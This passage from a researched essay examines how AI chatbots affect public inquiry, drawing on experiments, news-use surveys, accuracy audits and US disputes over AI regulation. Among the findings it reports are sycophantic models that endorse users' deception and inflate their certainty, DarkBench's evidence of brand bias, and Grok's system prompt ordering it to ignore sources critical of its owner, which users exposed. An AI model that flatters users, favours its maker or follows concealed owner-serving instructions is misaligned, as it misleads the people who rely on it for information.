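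Later work also suggests that AI writing suggestions can shift people's opinions. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024) cites a study by Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and others in which biased autocomplete shifted attitudes on other social issues. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024), which reviews several co-writing experiments, describes one in which suggestions influenced opinion most when they were whole paragraphs. Today's assistants can draft the entire letter, which might increase their influence, or reduce it if people who write less of the text feel less committed to it. Jakesch and colleagues tested a single topic and surveyed people right after they wrote, so their experiment does not show how long the shift lasts.

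### Chatbots that agree

Sycophancy is the tendency of AI systems to agree with or flatter users excessively. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than humans did, even when the users described deception or illegal acts. They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, described in the 2025 preprint, participants recalled a real conflict and discussed it over eight rounds with either an agreeable model or a less agreeable one. A single conversation with an agreeable model made people more certain that they were right and less willing to take responsibility and repair the relationship. Yet they trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again, which gives companies a reason to keep it sycophantic.

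*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje et al., 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people, covering gun control, abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. Talking to agreeable chatbots made people's political attitudes more extreme and made them overconfident. It also raised their opinion of themselves, according to PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*.

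Such agreement resembles the corporate influence Lindblom described, which mostly confirms what people already want. It also threatens mutual adjustment in a way that ordinary persuasion does not, because people who feel certain have little reason to look for terms others could accept.

In another experiment, with 1,711 people, Luettgau and colleagues found no such harm. GPT-4o affected belief in true and false statements no differently when it was instructed to support whatever the user already believed. Instructing it to argue for a randomly chosen side made no difference either. These null results don't rule out harm, because effects on individuals could be large and still cancel out in the average. An agreeable chatbot would entrench correct beliefs along with mistaken ones, and a chatbot that argues for random sides would push people towards the truth about as often as away from it.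 Flattery may also make people surer of their position without making them any more wrong about the facts.

### Whether ideas grow alike

If AI gives many people the same ideas, groups that should catch one another's mistakes may all overlook the same thing, as in the earlier calculation about shared blind spots. Most experiments on this use creative tasks. A much-cited 2024 study by Doshi and Hauser found that AI help made individual writers more creative but their collective work less diverse.

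*Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (2024) gave some participants strategies written by a language model and later asked them to come up with ideas unaided. Their ideas remained more alike than those of other participants, apparently because the AI had given them a common approach to the task that they kept using without its help.

In other experiments, AI did not make people's ideas more alike. In *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (2024), the ideas of people who saw no AI ideas grew more similar as the experiment went on. Heavy exposure to AI ideas made the collection of ideas more varied, whether or not participants knew where the ideas came from, while light exposure did not change the trend. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) reports that ideas did not become more alike when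 the AI wrote as a deliberately varied set of characters, although the study was too small to be conclusive.

How varied the AI's suggestions are may explain much of the disagreement. Padmakumar and He's study of argumentative essays, as summarised in *When Stereotypes GTG*, found that essays became more or less alike depending on how diverse the model's suggestions were. This suggests that developers could reduce the problem, but ordinary users rarely ask for ten different characters. The wider spread in *DeliberationBench* doesn't show that chatbots keep public debate varied, because people can disagree more sharply while all choosing from the same list of arguments. To test whether debate stays varied, researchers would have to compare people's reasons as well as their ratings.

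### Taking the AI away

Someone uses AI when it helps her do more than she otherwise would, and depends on it when she can no longer manage without it. Use and dependence can look exactly alike while the AI is available, so the way to tell them apart is to test what people can do after they lose it.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 Americans. Participants worked on fractions or reading questions, some with GPT-5 in a sidebar and some without it. The AI already had the solutions to the fraction problems, so participants could get one by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more problems. Participants could skip problems without penalty, so the researchers could use skipping to measure how readily they gave up.

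The people who had used AI did worse in all three experiments. They also skipped more often, at 20 percent compared with 11 percent in the first fractions experiment and 8 percent compared with 1 percent in the reading experiment. In the second fractions experiment, the difference in skipping was small enough to be due to chance.

| Test without the tool | When | Correct answers, AI group | Correct answers, comparison group |
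|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment (Liu and colleagues) | At once | 57% | 74% |
| Fractions, second experiment (Liu and colleagues) | At once | 71% | 77% |
| Reading comprehension (Liu and colleagues) | At once | 76% | 89% |
| California ballot measures (Ash and colleagues) | About six days later | 66% | 66% |

The first experiment probably exaggerated the harm. The researchers had excluded people who solved fewer than three practice problems, but weak participants in the AI group could pass by copying answers, so more of them stayed in the study. The second experiment screened people with a test before anyone had access to AI, and the gap shrank from 17 points to 6.

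How people used the AI seems to matter more than whether they had it. In the second experiment, 61 percent said they had mainly asked for answers, and they later got 65 percent of the problems right. Those who had asked for hints or explanations got 76 percent, about the same as the group that never had AI. People chose how to use it, so this doesn't prove that asking for hints caused the higher scores, but the groups had performed similarly beforehand.

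Some of the gap is missed practice, since the comparison group had just worked through eleven or twelve problems, while many AI users had copied the answers. A quarter of an hour is too short for anyone to forget how to add fractions. Liu and colleagues also suggest that quick answers make unaided work feel slower and harder by comparison, and that people who never struggle with a problem do not learn what they are capable of. They did not test whether the effects last even a few hours.

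Evidence over longer periods is mixed. Liu and colleagues cite Bastani and others, who found that high-school students who practised mathematics with GPT-4 did worse when they later worked without AI, although a version designed as a tutor did less harm. They also cite a trial by Barcaui in which undergraduates who had used AI for coursework later retained less. *More polished, not necessarily more learned* describes students who felt more engaged when they used ChatGPT but scored lower than classmates who studied in the usual way.

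Reviews that pool many studies are more favourable. According to *The calculator analogy*, four large reviews from 2025 linked AI to moderate to large gains in students' achievement, although one found smaller and more fragile gains in autonomy. *The Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence in Undergraduate Health Professions Education* combined 12 trials of personalised AI learning aids, with 955 students in total. Knowledge rose by about half a standard deviation, but the reviewers rated the certainty of this evidence as very low, and the range of effects they estimated for a new setting includes harm. AI that teachers fit into a course can evidently help students learn, but these reviews are weak evidence about people who use a chatbot to avoid the work.

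### A removal test with voters

In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher applied the removal test to a real political decision. In October 2024 they recruited 1,463 California voters and assigned each to one of three ballot measures, on the minimum wage, rent control or criminal penalties. Half could consult the state's official voter guide, and the other half could question a chatbot that drew its answers from that guide.

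While they had the tools, the chatbot group correctly answered about 89 percent of the questions whose answers lay deep in the guide, compared with 76 percent for the guide group, and were about half as likely to be highly confident of a wrong answer. The groups did not differ in accuracy on easy questions. Some of the gain came simply from the chatbot's ability to find information, since about a third of the messages participants sent were survey questions they had pasted in. But people also became more curious. They spent 80 percent longer looking into a question of their own, and about 12 percent opened information on the other two measures, compared with 7 percent.

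About six days later, participants took another quiz without either tool. Both groups got 66 percent right, and there was no significant difference in how well they explained their voting intentions. Unlike in Liu's experiments, the comparison group had also had help and then lost it.

Few people reopened their tool during the week. Those who went back to the chatbot scored 9 points higher on the quiz than chatbot users who did not, but their reasons were not clearly better. Those who went back to the guide gave better reasons but scored no higher. This fits Melumad and Yun's idea that people think harder when they have to put the information together themselves. It is equally possible that more thoughtful voters chose to reread the guide.

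### How far the results carry over

Fraction problems have right answers, so experiments with them cannot show whether AI weakens people's ability to decide what they want. Reading comprehension is a closer match, because people who give up on a difficult text will also give up on a zoning application. But Liu's participants lost nothing by skipping a question, whereas a resident who gives up may have to live next to a data centre. People with something at stake are more likely to persist, and they make up most of the attentive minority.

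Evidence from workplaces applies even less directly to public inquiry. Liu and colleagues cite an observational study by Budzyń and others on whether doctors who use AI during colonoscopies risk losing skill. Doctors repeat the same procedure many times, so a decline could show up fairly quickly. Most citizens examine a new law or planning proposal only occasionally and have less skill to lose, and for young people the greater danger may be that they never acquire the skill.

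The experiments also involved at most a few sessions with AI. None tested whether people who had relied on it for months could still work without it to understand an unfamiliar public issue, find out who was being harmed and think of alternatives. Brief studies could miss a slow decline in these abilities, but they could also exaggerate the harm if people learn over time when to ask for an answer and when to ask for a hint.

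Testing people after the AI is removed can also be too strict a measure for civic life. A Californian who fills in a mail ballot at home can keep the chatbot open, so the 13-point gain may matter more to her than what she remembers a week later. At a public hearing, though, she has to answer the developer's lawyer immediately and may not have time to consult a chatbot.

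## Audits, usage records and surveys of AI as a source of public information

The experiments on persuasion and learning gave a chatbot to people who had agreed to use one. The relevance of these results to public inquiry depends on how many people ask chatbots about public affairs on their own initiative, and on the quality of the answers.

### How many people get news from chatbots

The Reuters Institute, which studies journalism at the University of Oxford, surveyed about 97,500 people in 48 countries and territories in early 2026. Its *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026) reports that weekly use of chatbots for news rose from 7 to 10 percent in a year. The figure covers standalone chatbots such as ChatGPT but not the AI summaries that search engines now show. Use doubled to 14 percent in South Korea and 12 percent in Greece, but did not rise in the United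 States, Britain, France or Germany. Britain had the lowest figure of all, 4 percent.

Far more people have tried AI than rely on it for news. In a 2025 survey of six countries, 61 percent of people had used a standalone AI system and 34 percent used one weekly, according to the Social Science Research Council's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025). *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters, reports that only 6 percent got news from AI weekly. In a 2026 survey, only 1 percent called AI their main source of news, according to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026).

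The answers also depend heavily on the question. The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, has asked about AI and news in several ways. The figures below come from its *Relatively few Americans are getting news from AI chatbots like ChatGPT*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues' *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) and, for breaking news, *Overhyped?*, a Mediaite news report on another Pew poll.

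| Question to American adults | Date | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| How often do you get news from AI chatbots? | August 2025 | 2% often, 7% sometimes, 16% rarely, 75% never |
| Do you ever use chatbots to get news? | February 2026 | 13% yes |
| Do you ever use chatbots to search for information? | February 2026 | 42% yes |
| Do you ever read AI summaries at the top of search results? | February 2026 | 60% yes, 10% not sure |
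| Where do you turn first for breaking news? | 2025 | 1% a chatbot, 36% a preferred news organisation |

In August 2025, a quarter of Americans said they got news from chatbots at least rarely. Six months later, only 13 percent said they ever did. The figure probably fell because some people who chose "rarely" would have answered no to a yes-or-no question. Actual use almost certainly didn't halve, since the share of adults who used ChatGPT rose from 34 to 44 percent in the year to February 2026.

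As an estimate of AI use for public inquiry, 13 percent may be too low and 42 percent is surely too high. People might count asking a chatbot what a proposed AI law would do as searching for information, but they would also count asking how to descale a kettle. The 60 percent who read AI summaries may matter most, because they include people who never chose to consult an AI system.

### Heavy news readers use chatbots most

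The national averages understate how important chatbots are to the attentive minority Lindblom had in mind. The Reuters Institute found that 19 percent of people who were extremely interested in news used chatbots for news each week, compared with 7 percent of those who were not very interested. Use was also above average at both political extremes, at 16 percent on the far left and 15 percent on the far right. If chatbots mislead people, they may therefore first mislead some of those who speak at council meetings.

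These users have some protection because they also read more outlets and use more kinds of media than other people. Many also ask what look like probing questions. Across 45 markets, 42 percent of those who used chatbots for news asked follow-up questions, and 33 percent asked how reliable a source was. Checking sources was particularly common in Hong Kong and Turkey, which have little press freedom. Readers there who doubt an official account may have few other places to ask. A survey can't show whether chatbots answer them honestly.

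About 44 percent of chatbot users trusted news from chatbots, compared with 17 percent of non-users. Using chatbots may have increased people's trust, or people who already trusted chatbots may have been more likely to start using them. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, only 24 percent of Americans who got news from chatbots found it easy to tell what was true, and about half at least sometimes saw news there that they thought was inaccurate. Many users therefore know that the answers can be wrong but keep asking, which is reasonable if they check what matters to them and otherwise risky.

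Trust is also hard to measure. Only 6 percent of Britons told the Reuters Institute that they trusted chatbots' answers about news, but BBC research cited by the EBU found that just over a third of British adults completely trusted AI to produce accurate summaries. People may see summarising as clerical work that requires less judgement than news, although summarising a bill requires a lot of judgement about what to leave out.

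### The broadcasters' audit

In October 2025, the EBU and the BBC published the largest audit of chatbots' answers about news. In late May and early June 2025, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries collected answers to 30 questions from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, in 14 languages. They chose questions that audiences had asked, such as "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?"

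The journalists judged 2,709 answers on accuracy, sourcing, the separation of opinion from fact, context, and whether the assistant had added opinions that were not in its source. For each criterion, they recorded no issues, some issues or significant issues. Forty-five percent of the answers had at least one significant issue, and 81 percent had an issue of some kind.

| Assistant | Answers with any significant issue | Answers with a significant sourcing issue |
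|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

The 45 percent includes answers with any significant issue, not only false answers. Significant accuracy problems affected 20 percent of answers, and missing context affected 14 percent. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31 percent, and Gemini accounted for more than half of them. Without Gemini, the share of answers with a significant issue would have been about 34 percent.

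Poor sourcing still matters because a citation lets a user check an answer. When asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini presented jokes from a satirical Radio France segment as news. It linked to a British newspaper's video that contained none of the information in the answer. A reader who saw the link without opening it might have trusted the answer more, though opening it would have shown that something was wrong.

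The error rate varied with the question, even when the EBU excluded sourcing problems. Significant issues appeared in 9 percent of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 football World Cup, 46 percent of answers about how President Trump had calculated his tariffs, and 48 percent of answers about whether he was starting a trade war. Questions about AI rules are more like the tariff question, because the details are technical, the rules keep changing and the parties dispute what they mean. The assistants refused only 17 of 3,113 questions, a total that includes the broadcasters' own additional questions.

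The audit is an imperfect guide to everyday use. The judges worked for organisations that compete with chatbots for audiences and want more control over how AI companies use their reporting. They also told each assistant to use their own broadcaster's material where possible, which most people would not do. Nobody scored answers from a search engine or a journalist in the same way, so the audit can't show that people would have been better informed without the assistants.

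The 45 percent figure is also out of date. The share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51 percent in the BBC's first audit, published in February 2025, to 37 percent in its part of the second. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested. The EBU was still citing the 45 percent figure in July 2026 (Advanced Television, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media*, 2026).

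### The same question every day

In 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact ran a test that comes closer to what a citizen needs. Every day for ten weeks from mid-July, it put the same 22 questions to Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as asylum support and whether voters need identification. Judges scored the answers for factual accuracy, openness about sources and uncertainty, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility, which included balance.

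Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* calls the results mixed. The models answered many of the questions reliably, and none repeated the main falsehoods circulating about the more sensitive ones. The errors tended to involve facts that had changed. TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report on the study, gives several examples. On 15 September, DeepSeek still named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had replaced him in July. Some chatbots said asylum seekers receive £8.86 a week, but the rate had risen to £9.95 in June 2025.

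Gemini made a subtler mistake when asked how many migrants had arrived in small boats in the first half of 2026. It subtracted July's arrivals from the total up to 1 August and got 12,210. The subtraction was correct, but the answer included people who had arrived on 1 August. Few readers would catch this error, and it is too small to matter much. More worryingly, Full Fact found that several models gave rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied to all of it. American AI law also differs from state to state, so a worker who asked whether an employer must disclose its use of a hiring program could get another state's answer and drop a valid complaint.

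In a separate trial, which began in February 2026, Full Fact's reporters asked several Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT about false claims just before publishing articles that debunked them. Full Fact counted 39 major errors in the first five months, most of them about images and footage from breaking news. It did not say how many answers it had checked, so the count gives no error rate. The reporters had also deliberately picked claims that were fooling people. Some chatbots gave corrected answers within days, often citing Full Fact's article. They could repeat the correction because a person had noticed the error, checked it and published the result.

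*Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) reports a similar pattern in other tests. Chatbots got facts right but failed on context and judgement, sometimes in ways that lent credibility to conspiracy theories. Audits that score single facts would miss many of these failures, just as they would miss an option left out of an otherwise accurate list of policies.

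### Questions about AI companies and AI rules

None of these audits was designed to test whether a chatbot favours its maker when asked about AI risk or regulation. Few published audits are, which is a serious gap because such audits would be the most direct test of circularity in AI policy.

The closest evidence concerns how chatbots treat their developers' products. *DarkBench*, a 2025 study by Esben Kran and others, tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral and Google for six kinds of manipulative behaviour. One was brand bias, such as ranking the developer's own chatbot above its rivals. The study found that some models favoured their developers' products, which shows that a commercial interest can affect a chatbot's answers. Recommending one's own product is cruder than playing down the case for a law, though, and users are more likely to expect it.

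In February 2025, users of Grok 3, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, got it to display its system prompt, the instructions a company gives a model before a conversation begins. The prompt included an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said that a new employee had added the line without approval, and the company removed it. The instruction protected Musk's reputation rather than his position on any AI law, but the same method would also work to protect an owner's position on AI law.

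An audit of AI policy answers would not be hard to run. Researchers could ask chatbots from five companies to rate each of the five companies, then arrange the ratings in a grid. If every chatbot were fair, a company that behaved badly would get low marks from all five. A chatbot that favoured its maker would rate that company higher than the other four did, after allowing for how generous it was in general. The grid would miss a bias shared by the whole industry. To find that, the researchers would also have to ask about comparable rules for other industries and record which options each chatbot raised without prompting. They would also need to test the apps that people use, since a company can add instructions to its public app that are absent from the version it sells to other developers.

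### How Grok's political answers changed in July 2025

Grok also provides the best documented case of an owner changing a deployed chatbot's political answers. Outsiders could see much of what happened because of a promise xAI made after an earlier incident. On 14 May 2025, Grok started replying to unrelated posts on X, Musk's social network, with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI said the next day that someone had made an unauthorised change to the system prompt, and promised to publish Grok's prompts from then on.

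Musk had complained that Grok's answers leaned left, and said he wanted it to be politically neutral. On 6 July, xAI added a line to the published prompt saying that Grok should not shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Two days later, Grok produced antisemitic posts, some of them praising Hitler. xAI removed the line, apologised, and blamed a separate update, active for 16 hours, that had made Grok too likely to repeat extremist posts by X users.

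Less visible changes to Grok are more relevant to public inquiry. On 10 July, a user complained that Grok had named misinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilisation. Musk called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it in the morning. The next day's version named low fertility rates, a longstanding concern of Musk's. *The New York Times* later asked successive versions of Grok 41 political questions written by the research organisation NORC. By 11 July, more than half of the answers had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy. About a third, mostly on social issues, had moved to the left.

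The *Times* analysis shows how easily an owner can change a chatbot's answers, since a few sentences in a system prompt applied to everyone who asked Grok a question. It does not show that the new answers were less accurate than the old ones, or that they changed any reader's mind. Outsiders noticed because Grok replies in public, Musk announced what he was doing, and xAI had published the prompts. A company that kept its prompt secret, or changed its model through training, would leave no such evidence. Daily questioning like Full Fact's could still detect a sudden shift if the list included the right questions.

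### What conversation records show

Audits show how a chatbot answers researchers' questions, while records of real conversations show what people ask and how they respond to the answers. Companies hold most of these records and share few of them.

OpenAI's *How People Use ChatGPT*, a 2025 working paper written with outside economists, used automated classifiers to sort a large sample of messages by purpose. The share of messages seeking information rose from 14 to 24 percent in a year. This category includes products and recipes as well as current events, so the increase confirms only that people increasingly use ChatGPT as they would a search engine.

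*Who's in Charge?*, a January 2026 Anthropic study by Mrinank Sharma and others, looked more directly for harm in about 1.5 million conversations from a single week in December 2025. The researchers looked for what they called disempowerment, in which a conversation could distort someone's picture of reality, lead her to value judgements that were not really her own, or lead her to act against her values. They first filtered out exchanges where this was very unlikely, such as routine coding help. A Claude model then rated the rest on a scale from none to severe, and the researchers compared a sample of its ratings with human ones.

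The potential for severe distortion of a user's view of reality appeared in about 1 conversation in 1,300, of value judgements in about 1 in 2,100, and of actions in about 1 in 6,000. Mild cases were much more common, appearing in between 1 in 70 and 1 in 50 conversations. In a typical severe case, Claude enthusiastically confirmed a user's unfounded theory, passed moral judgement on the user's partner, or wrote a personal message that the user sent unchanged. The rates were highest in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health, so the study is only indirect evidence about politics.

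Its categories fit the chain of self-correction well. A distorted picture of reality would affect the first two links, and borrowed value judgements the third.

Users tended to give higher ratings to conversations with the potential for disempowerment than to other conversations. Their ratings fell below average when there were signs that they had acted on the AI's judgement and regretted it, but not when they had apparently acted on a distorted belief. A company that trained its model only to win users' approval would therefore also train it to cause some of this harm. This agrees with the earlier experiments on sycophancy. Such conversations also seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers based that trend on conversations that users had chosen to rate, and could not explain it.

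Anthropic had a conflict of interest in studying itself, and it chose the definitions, the classifier and what to publish. The finding about approval gives some reason to trust the study, because a company trying to flatter itself would be unlikely to publish that finding. A more basic limitation is that transcripts show the potential for harm but seldom the harm itself. The researchers could not see whether a user later checked the answer, asked a friend or changed her mind. The classifier was also not designed to detect accurate answers that left out an alternative. Independent researchers could look for such omissions in public collections such as WildChat, which contains about a million conversations that users agreed to share. However, people who know that researchers will read their chats may ask different questions.

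### Fewer visits to news sites

AI can also weaken inquiry among people who never use it, by drawing readers away from the reporters they rely on to notice much of what goes wrong. Google search traffic to more than 2,500 websites fell by 33 percent between November 2024 and November 2025, and by 38 percent in the United States, according to figures from the analytics company Chartbeat that the Reuters Institute cites. Publishers expected to lose another 43 percent of their search traffic over the next three years.

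It is unclear how much of the fall AI summaries caused. Google mostly leaves them off searches for breaking news. The share of people who are very or extremely interested in news has fallen by 13 percentage points since 2021, which would reduce visits even without AI summaries. Other changes at Google also affect traffic. The British publisher Reach lost 46 percent of its traffic from Google Discover, a personalised feed, in the second half of 2025. Its chief executive blamed the feed's emphasis on video and posts by ordinary users.

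In March 2025, Pew used browsing records to track the Google searches of 900 American adults. They clicked on an ordinary result in 8 percent of visits to pages with an AI summary, compared with 15 percent of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a source inside the summary in 1 percent of visits to pages that had one. Google shows summaries more often for some kinds of question than for others, so part of the difference may come from what people were asking. Measuring the summaries' effect properly would require an experiment that randomly hid them.

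Surveys give a more favourable picture. Among those who used chatbots for news, 42 percent told the Reuters Institute that they always or often clicked through to the original source, close to the 44 percent for search engines. This may be because chatbots differ from search summaries, but people may also overstate how often they check. Because so few people get news from chatbots, only 4 percent of all respondents said they regularly clicked through from AI, compared with 19 percent from search. Chatbot users were more likely than others to say they clicked to verify a story or learn about its source. Chatbots may therefore send publishers fewer but more sceptical visitors.

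If a site got 30 percent of its visits from Google searches, to take an invented figure, a one-third drop in that traffic would reduce its total visits by about 10 percent. A national newspaper with subscribers could survive that more easily than a small local site that depends on advertising. The Chartbeat total does not separate the two kinds of site, or show whether any site stopped covering planning meetings as a result.

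Losing even one reporter could matter if everyone else relied on the same AI. In the earlier illustration of a shared blind spot, nine groups used the same tool and a tenth worked without it, and together they had a 55 percent chance of spotting a defect in an AI rule. If the tenth group were a local newspaper and it closed, the chance would fall to 43 percent. If all ten had worked independently, losing one would have lowered the chance only from 89 to 87 percent.

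## Polls and case records of disputes over AI rules

If circularity holds, citizens will mostly want what the most powerful participants already want. We can check this fairly directly in disputes over AI rules by comparing what citizens told pollsters with what AI companies and their allies asked for and what governments did.

### What people told pollsters

In an NBC exit poll at the November 2026 midterm elections, two-thirds of American voters said AI would harm society more than it would help, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. The other figures in the table come from Blaze Media's *The divisive issue that could decide the midterms* (2026), Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* and, for Australia, The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

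| Subject of the question | Pollster and date | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Growing use of AI in daily life | Pew, United States, 2025 | About 50% more concerned than excited, about 10% more excited |
| Opinion of AI | Data for Progress, United States, 2026 | About 50% favourable |
| Effect of AI on society | NBC exit poll, November 2026 | About 67% more harm than help |
| Weight of AI and data centres in choosing a candidate | NBC exit poll, November 2026 | 56% "crucial" or "a major factor" |
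| AI as risk or opportunity | JWS Research, Australia, August 2026 | 44% risk, 17% opportunity, 28% conflicted, 10% unsure |

About half of Americans had a favourable opinion of AI in the same year that two-thirds of voters expected it to do more harm than good. The polls surveyed different people, but one person could hold both views, for example if she likes her own chatbot but fears for other people's jobs. The change from one half in 2025 to two-thirds in 2026 does not establish a trend, because the questions differ.

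None of these questions is about a rule. Someone who expects harm might want audits, a tax, a ban, or no action at all because she distrusts the government even more than the companies. In the syndicated report NDTV Profit published, Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden who works for a progressive advocacy group, said voters were "very much on the side of the more safeguards and more regulation", but he has an interest in saying so. Local votes are better evidence because they are on an actual rule, and 43 cities voted to restrict data centres. But such votes probably take place where feeling is already strong, and a resident may vote against a data centre because of her electricity bill and have no opinion about AI.

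Wording would matter even more in a poll on who should regulate AI. The White House has asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard", while its critics describe the same policy as stopping states from protecting their residents. Both descriptions are partly accurate, and they would probably draw quite different answers. We would learn more from a deliberative poll, provided its briefing explained what the state laws require.

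Sources also disagree about how much voters care. Days before the election, the newsletter HR NEWS (2026) wrote in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* that voters did not yet rank AI high among the issues that decide their votes. The exit poll's 56 percent can be consistent with this, because a voter can call six issues major factors and still put AI sixth. The poll also combined AI with data centres, which affect bills and neighbourhoods more immediately than a law on testing AI models does. If most voters don't base their votes on AI, officials can safely ignore the majority's view, and companies can prevail without changing anyone's mind.

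The polls give the least evidence about what voters knew, which is the best guide to whether their opinions came from inquiry. A voter could give any of these answers without knowing that her state had an AI law or that anyone was trying to override it.

### Whether companies shaped these views

The polls are evidence against the simplest version of circularity. Most voters expected harm from AI even though companies with enormous resources promoted it and the president favoured light regulation. In Pew's 2025 poll, about half of each party was more concerned than excited about AI, so Republicans were not simply following their president. Data for Progress found that opinion varied with age and sex, with 61 percent of people under 45 holding a favourable view and 52 percent of older people an unfavourable one. Such variation would be less likely if everybody had absorbed a single message.

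AI companies do not all want the same thing, and some of the public's fear may come from the industry. Executives have warned for years that their products could be catastrophic. Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia drew on these warnings in his November victory speech, saying that "tech titans build bunkers" while they warn of human extinction. Anthropic has helped pay for campaigns in favour of regulation. Voters who adopt its position have taken their view from a company just as much as voters who adopt the view of a company opposed to regulation.

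The rival companies also support fairly similar policies. They disagree over audits, incident reports and whether Washington or the states should make the rules. The questions of who should own the most powerful AI systems and who should receive the profits are closer to what Lindblom meant by grand issues. Some candidates did raise AI's effect on inequality, and House progressives introduced a resolution against bailing out AI companies if the boom collapses. The polls show that companies failed to make people like AI, but circularity could still affect opinion on questions that few people have considered.

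### The attempt to override state AI laws

American states have passed many AI laws while Congress has debated a national one. Technology companies that favour pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state law, argue that differing state rules are costly and slow innovation. Critics reply that Congress would remove protections without providing equally strong ones.

In July 2025, the Senate rejected a broad pre-emption proposal by 99 votes to 1, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress’s Hands* (2026). The White House and Republican leaders in the House kept trying. PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption* describes two failed attempts to attach pre-emption to unrelated legislation, followed by a plan to add it to a package of bills on children's online safety. A citizen who follows AI policy could easily miss a pre-emption clause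 in a bill about something else.

In December 2025 President Trump also tried to act without Congress by signing Executive Order 14365, which set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. The Commerce Department had 90 days to identify such laws, but National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* listed that review among several parts of the plan that had stalled by spring.

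Pressure may still have worked in Colorado, which had passed one of the most sweeping state AI laws in 2024. Musk's xAI and the Justice Department sued over it. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on giving people notice. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, said the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements" (Broadband Breakfast, *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026). Colorado may have had other reasons for rewriting its law, but the case fits what Lindblom called the privileged position of business, because a government retreated without losing a case or a vote.

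Other states went ahead with AI legislation. Connecticut's legislature passed a bipartisan bill on AI in employment and consumer services in May 2026, and California passed several laws in September.

The options before Congress changed during 2026. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed pre-empting state laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Their later bill, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It would not pre-empt general laws, protections for minors or rules for businesses that use AI.

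After Democrats won both chambers in November, Trahan began rewriting the bill to override only state laws that demand less of developers than it does. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, note that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. At the start of December 2026, Congress had not passed a statute that overrides state AI laws in general. The Federal Trade Commission had proposed a policy statement claiming that federal rules already pre-empt some of those laws, but EPIC disputes that claim.

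Politicians and professional advocates took most of the visible actions in this dispute. EPIC responded to each federal move, sometimes within a day, but its director is a litigator and the arguments were about legal authority. Ordinary voters affected the outcome mainly through the change of majority, which also had many other causes. The dispute shows a policy changing under pressure from several sides, but it is much weaker evidence that citizens understood pre-emption and formed a view of it.

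### Money in the 2026 elections

Two networks of political committees fought over AI regulation in the midterms. Leading the Future wanted light federal rules, while Public First supported stricter oversight. Leading the Future's donors included the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reported that half of the $80 million Public First had raised came from Anthropic.

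| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Money raised or committed | About $140 million | At least $80 million |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Congressional candidates elected | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |
| Democratic primary in Manhattan | $8 million against Alex Bores, who lost | $15 million for Bores |

The spending and results in the table come from an NDTV Profit report published when two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided. The win rates are a poor measure of influence because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats, who were likely to win without its money. Daily Caller News Foundation, citing a *WIRED* report, said that most of the network's candidates in competitive races lost.

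Leading the Future's best-known success was the defeat in June of Bores, the New York legislator who had designed the state's AI law. His loss looked like a warning to other politicians. But his supporters at Public First spent nearly twice as much as Leading the Future spent against him, so if money had decided the race, he should have won. Voters may have preferred another candidate for reasons unrelated to AI.

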